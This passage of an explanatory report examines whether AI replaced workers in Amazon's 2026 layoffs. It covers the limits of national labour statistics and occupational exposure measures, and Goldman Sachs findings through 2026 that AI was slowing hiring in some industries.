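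Even if AI caused the entire gap, the finding would fit Amazon's cuts poorly. The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people. Young workers in exposed jobs were no more likely to leave or lose a job than before. Amazon dismissed existing staff, including directors and senior developers, and then recruited 11,000 interns and junior employees. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of California unemployment claims that is closer to Amazon's situation. It found suggestive signs of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

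### Why national figures can miss a few large companies

Amazon's two rounds of layoffs would equal only about 0.02% of US workers even if every job had been in the United States. If ten companies had each replaced 30,000 American office workers with AI and none had found new work, the unemployment rate would have risen by about 0.2 percentage points. Economists would struggle to distinguish that from the effects of tariffs or interest rates. Most of those workers would find other jobs, so the effect would be even smaller.

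The main monthly household survey includes too few software developers or recruiters to study either group alone. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found it very noisy when they divided workers by both age and occupation. Exposure measures describe occupations, not employers, so a developer who uses Kiro all day at Amazon gets the same score as one at an insurance company that bans AI tools. If Amazon replaced 1,000 developers with AI and insurers hired all of them, the national count of developers would not change.

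Total layoffs can also fall while layoffs in a single industry rise. Announced US layoffs fell 10% in the first four months of 2026 compared with a year earlier, to about 300,000, but more than 85,000 of them were in technology, according to Business Report's *AI isn’t crushing the labor market*. Unemployment figures can also lag behind layoffs. Most of the US employees Amazon cut in January had 90 days to find another role at the company, which kept many of them out of the figures until late April.

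Because of these gaps, the data can't rule out that AI replaced people at Amazon, but the gaps aren't evidence that it did. National statistics are much better at ruling out a large effect across the economy than one at a single employer.

### Whether the picture changed during 2026

Signs that AI was affecting employment became clearer over the year, mostly in hiring. In August, Goldman described the drag on hiring as "clearly visible" but limited to a few industries and groups of workers. In late October, it reported that the effects had spread from technology to finance, telecommunications and administrative services (Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*).

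In its December update, Goldman found that industries that had adopted more AI had weaker job growth outside manufacturing and higher unemployment, a statistically significant relationship that went beyond its findings a year earlier (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). Unemployment among young technology workers had risen above the rate for all technology workers. As of June, the bank's economists estimated that AI was reducing employment in affected industries by a net 11,000 jobs a month. That is less than 1% of monthly US layoffs, although part of the loss comes from jobs that companies never filled.

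Goldman counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI since May 2023, but only about 1,200 in October 2026. In early November, the four-week average of new unemployment claims was 195,000 a week, the lowest on record. US payrolls then fell by 6,000 in November, although forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000. Goldman's economists expect AI to displace more workers after 2027 and think a recession could speed this up.

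The later figures make it more believable that a technology company would need fewer office workers because of AI. They are weaker evidence about January, when Goldman had found no such relationship across the economy. They also mostly show employers slowing their hiring. Amazon could have relied on slower hiring, but it cut 30,000 existing jobs instead.
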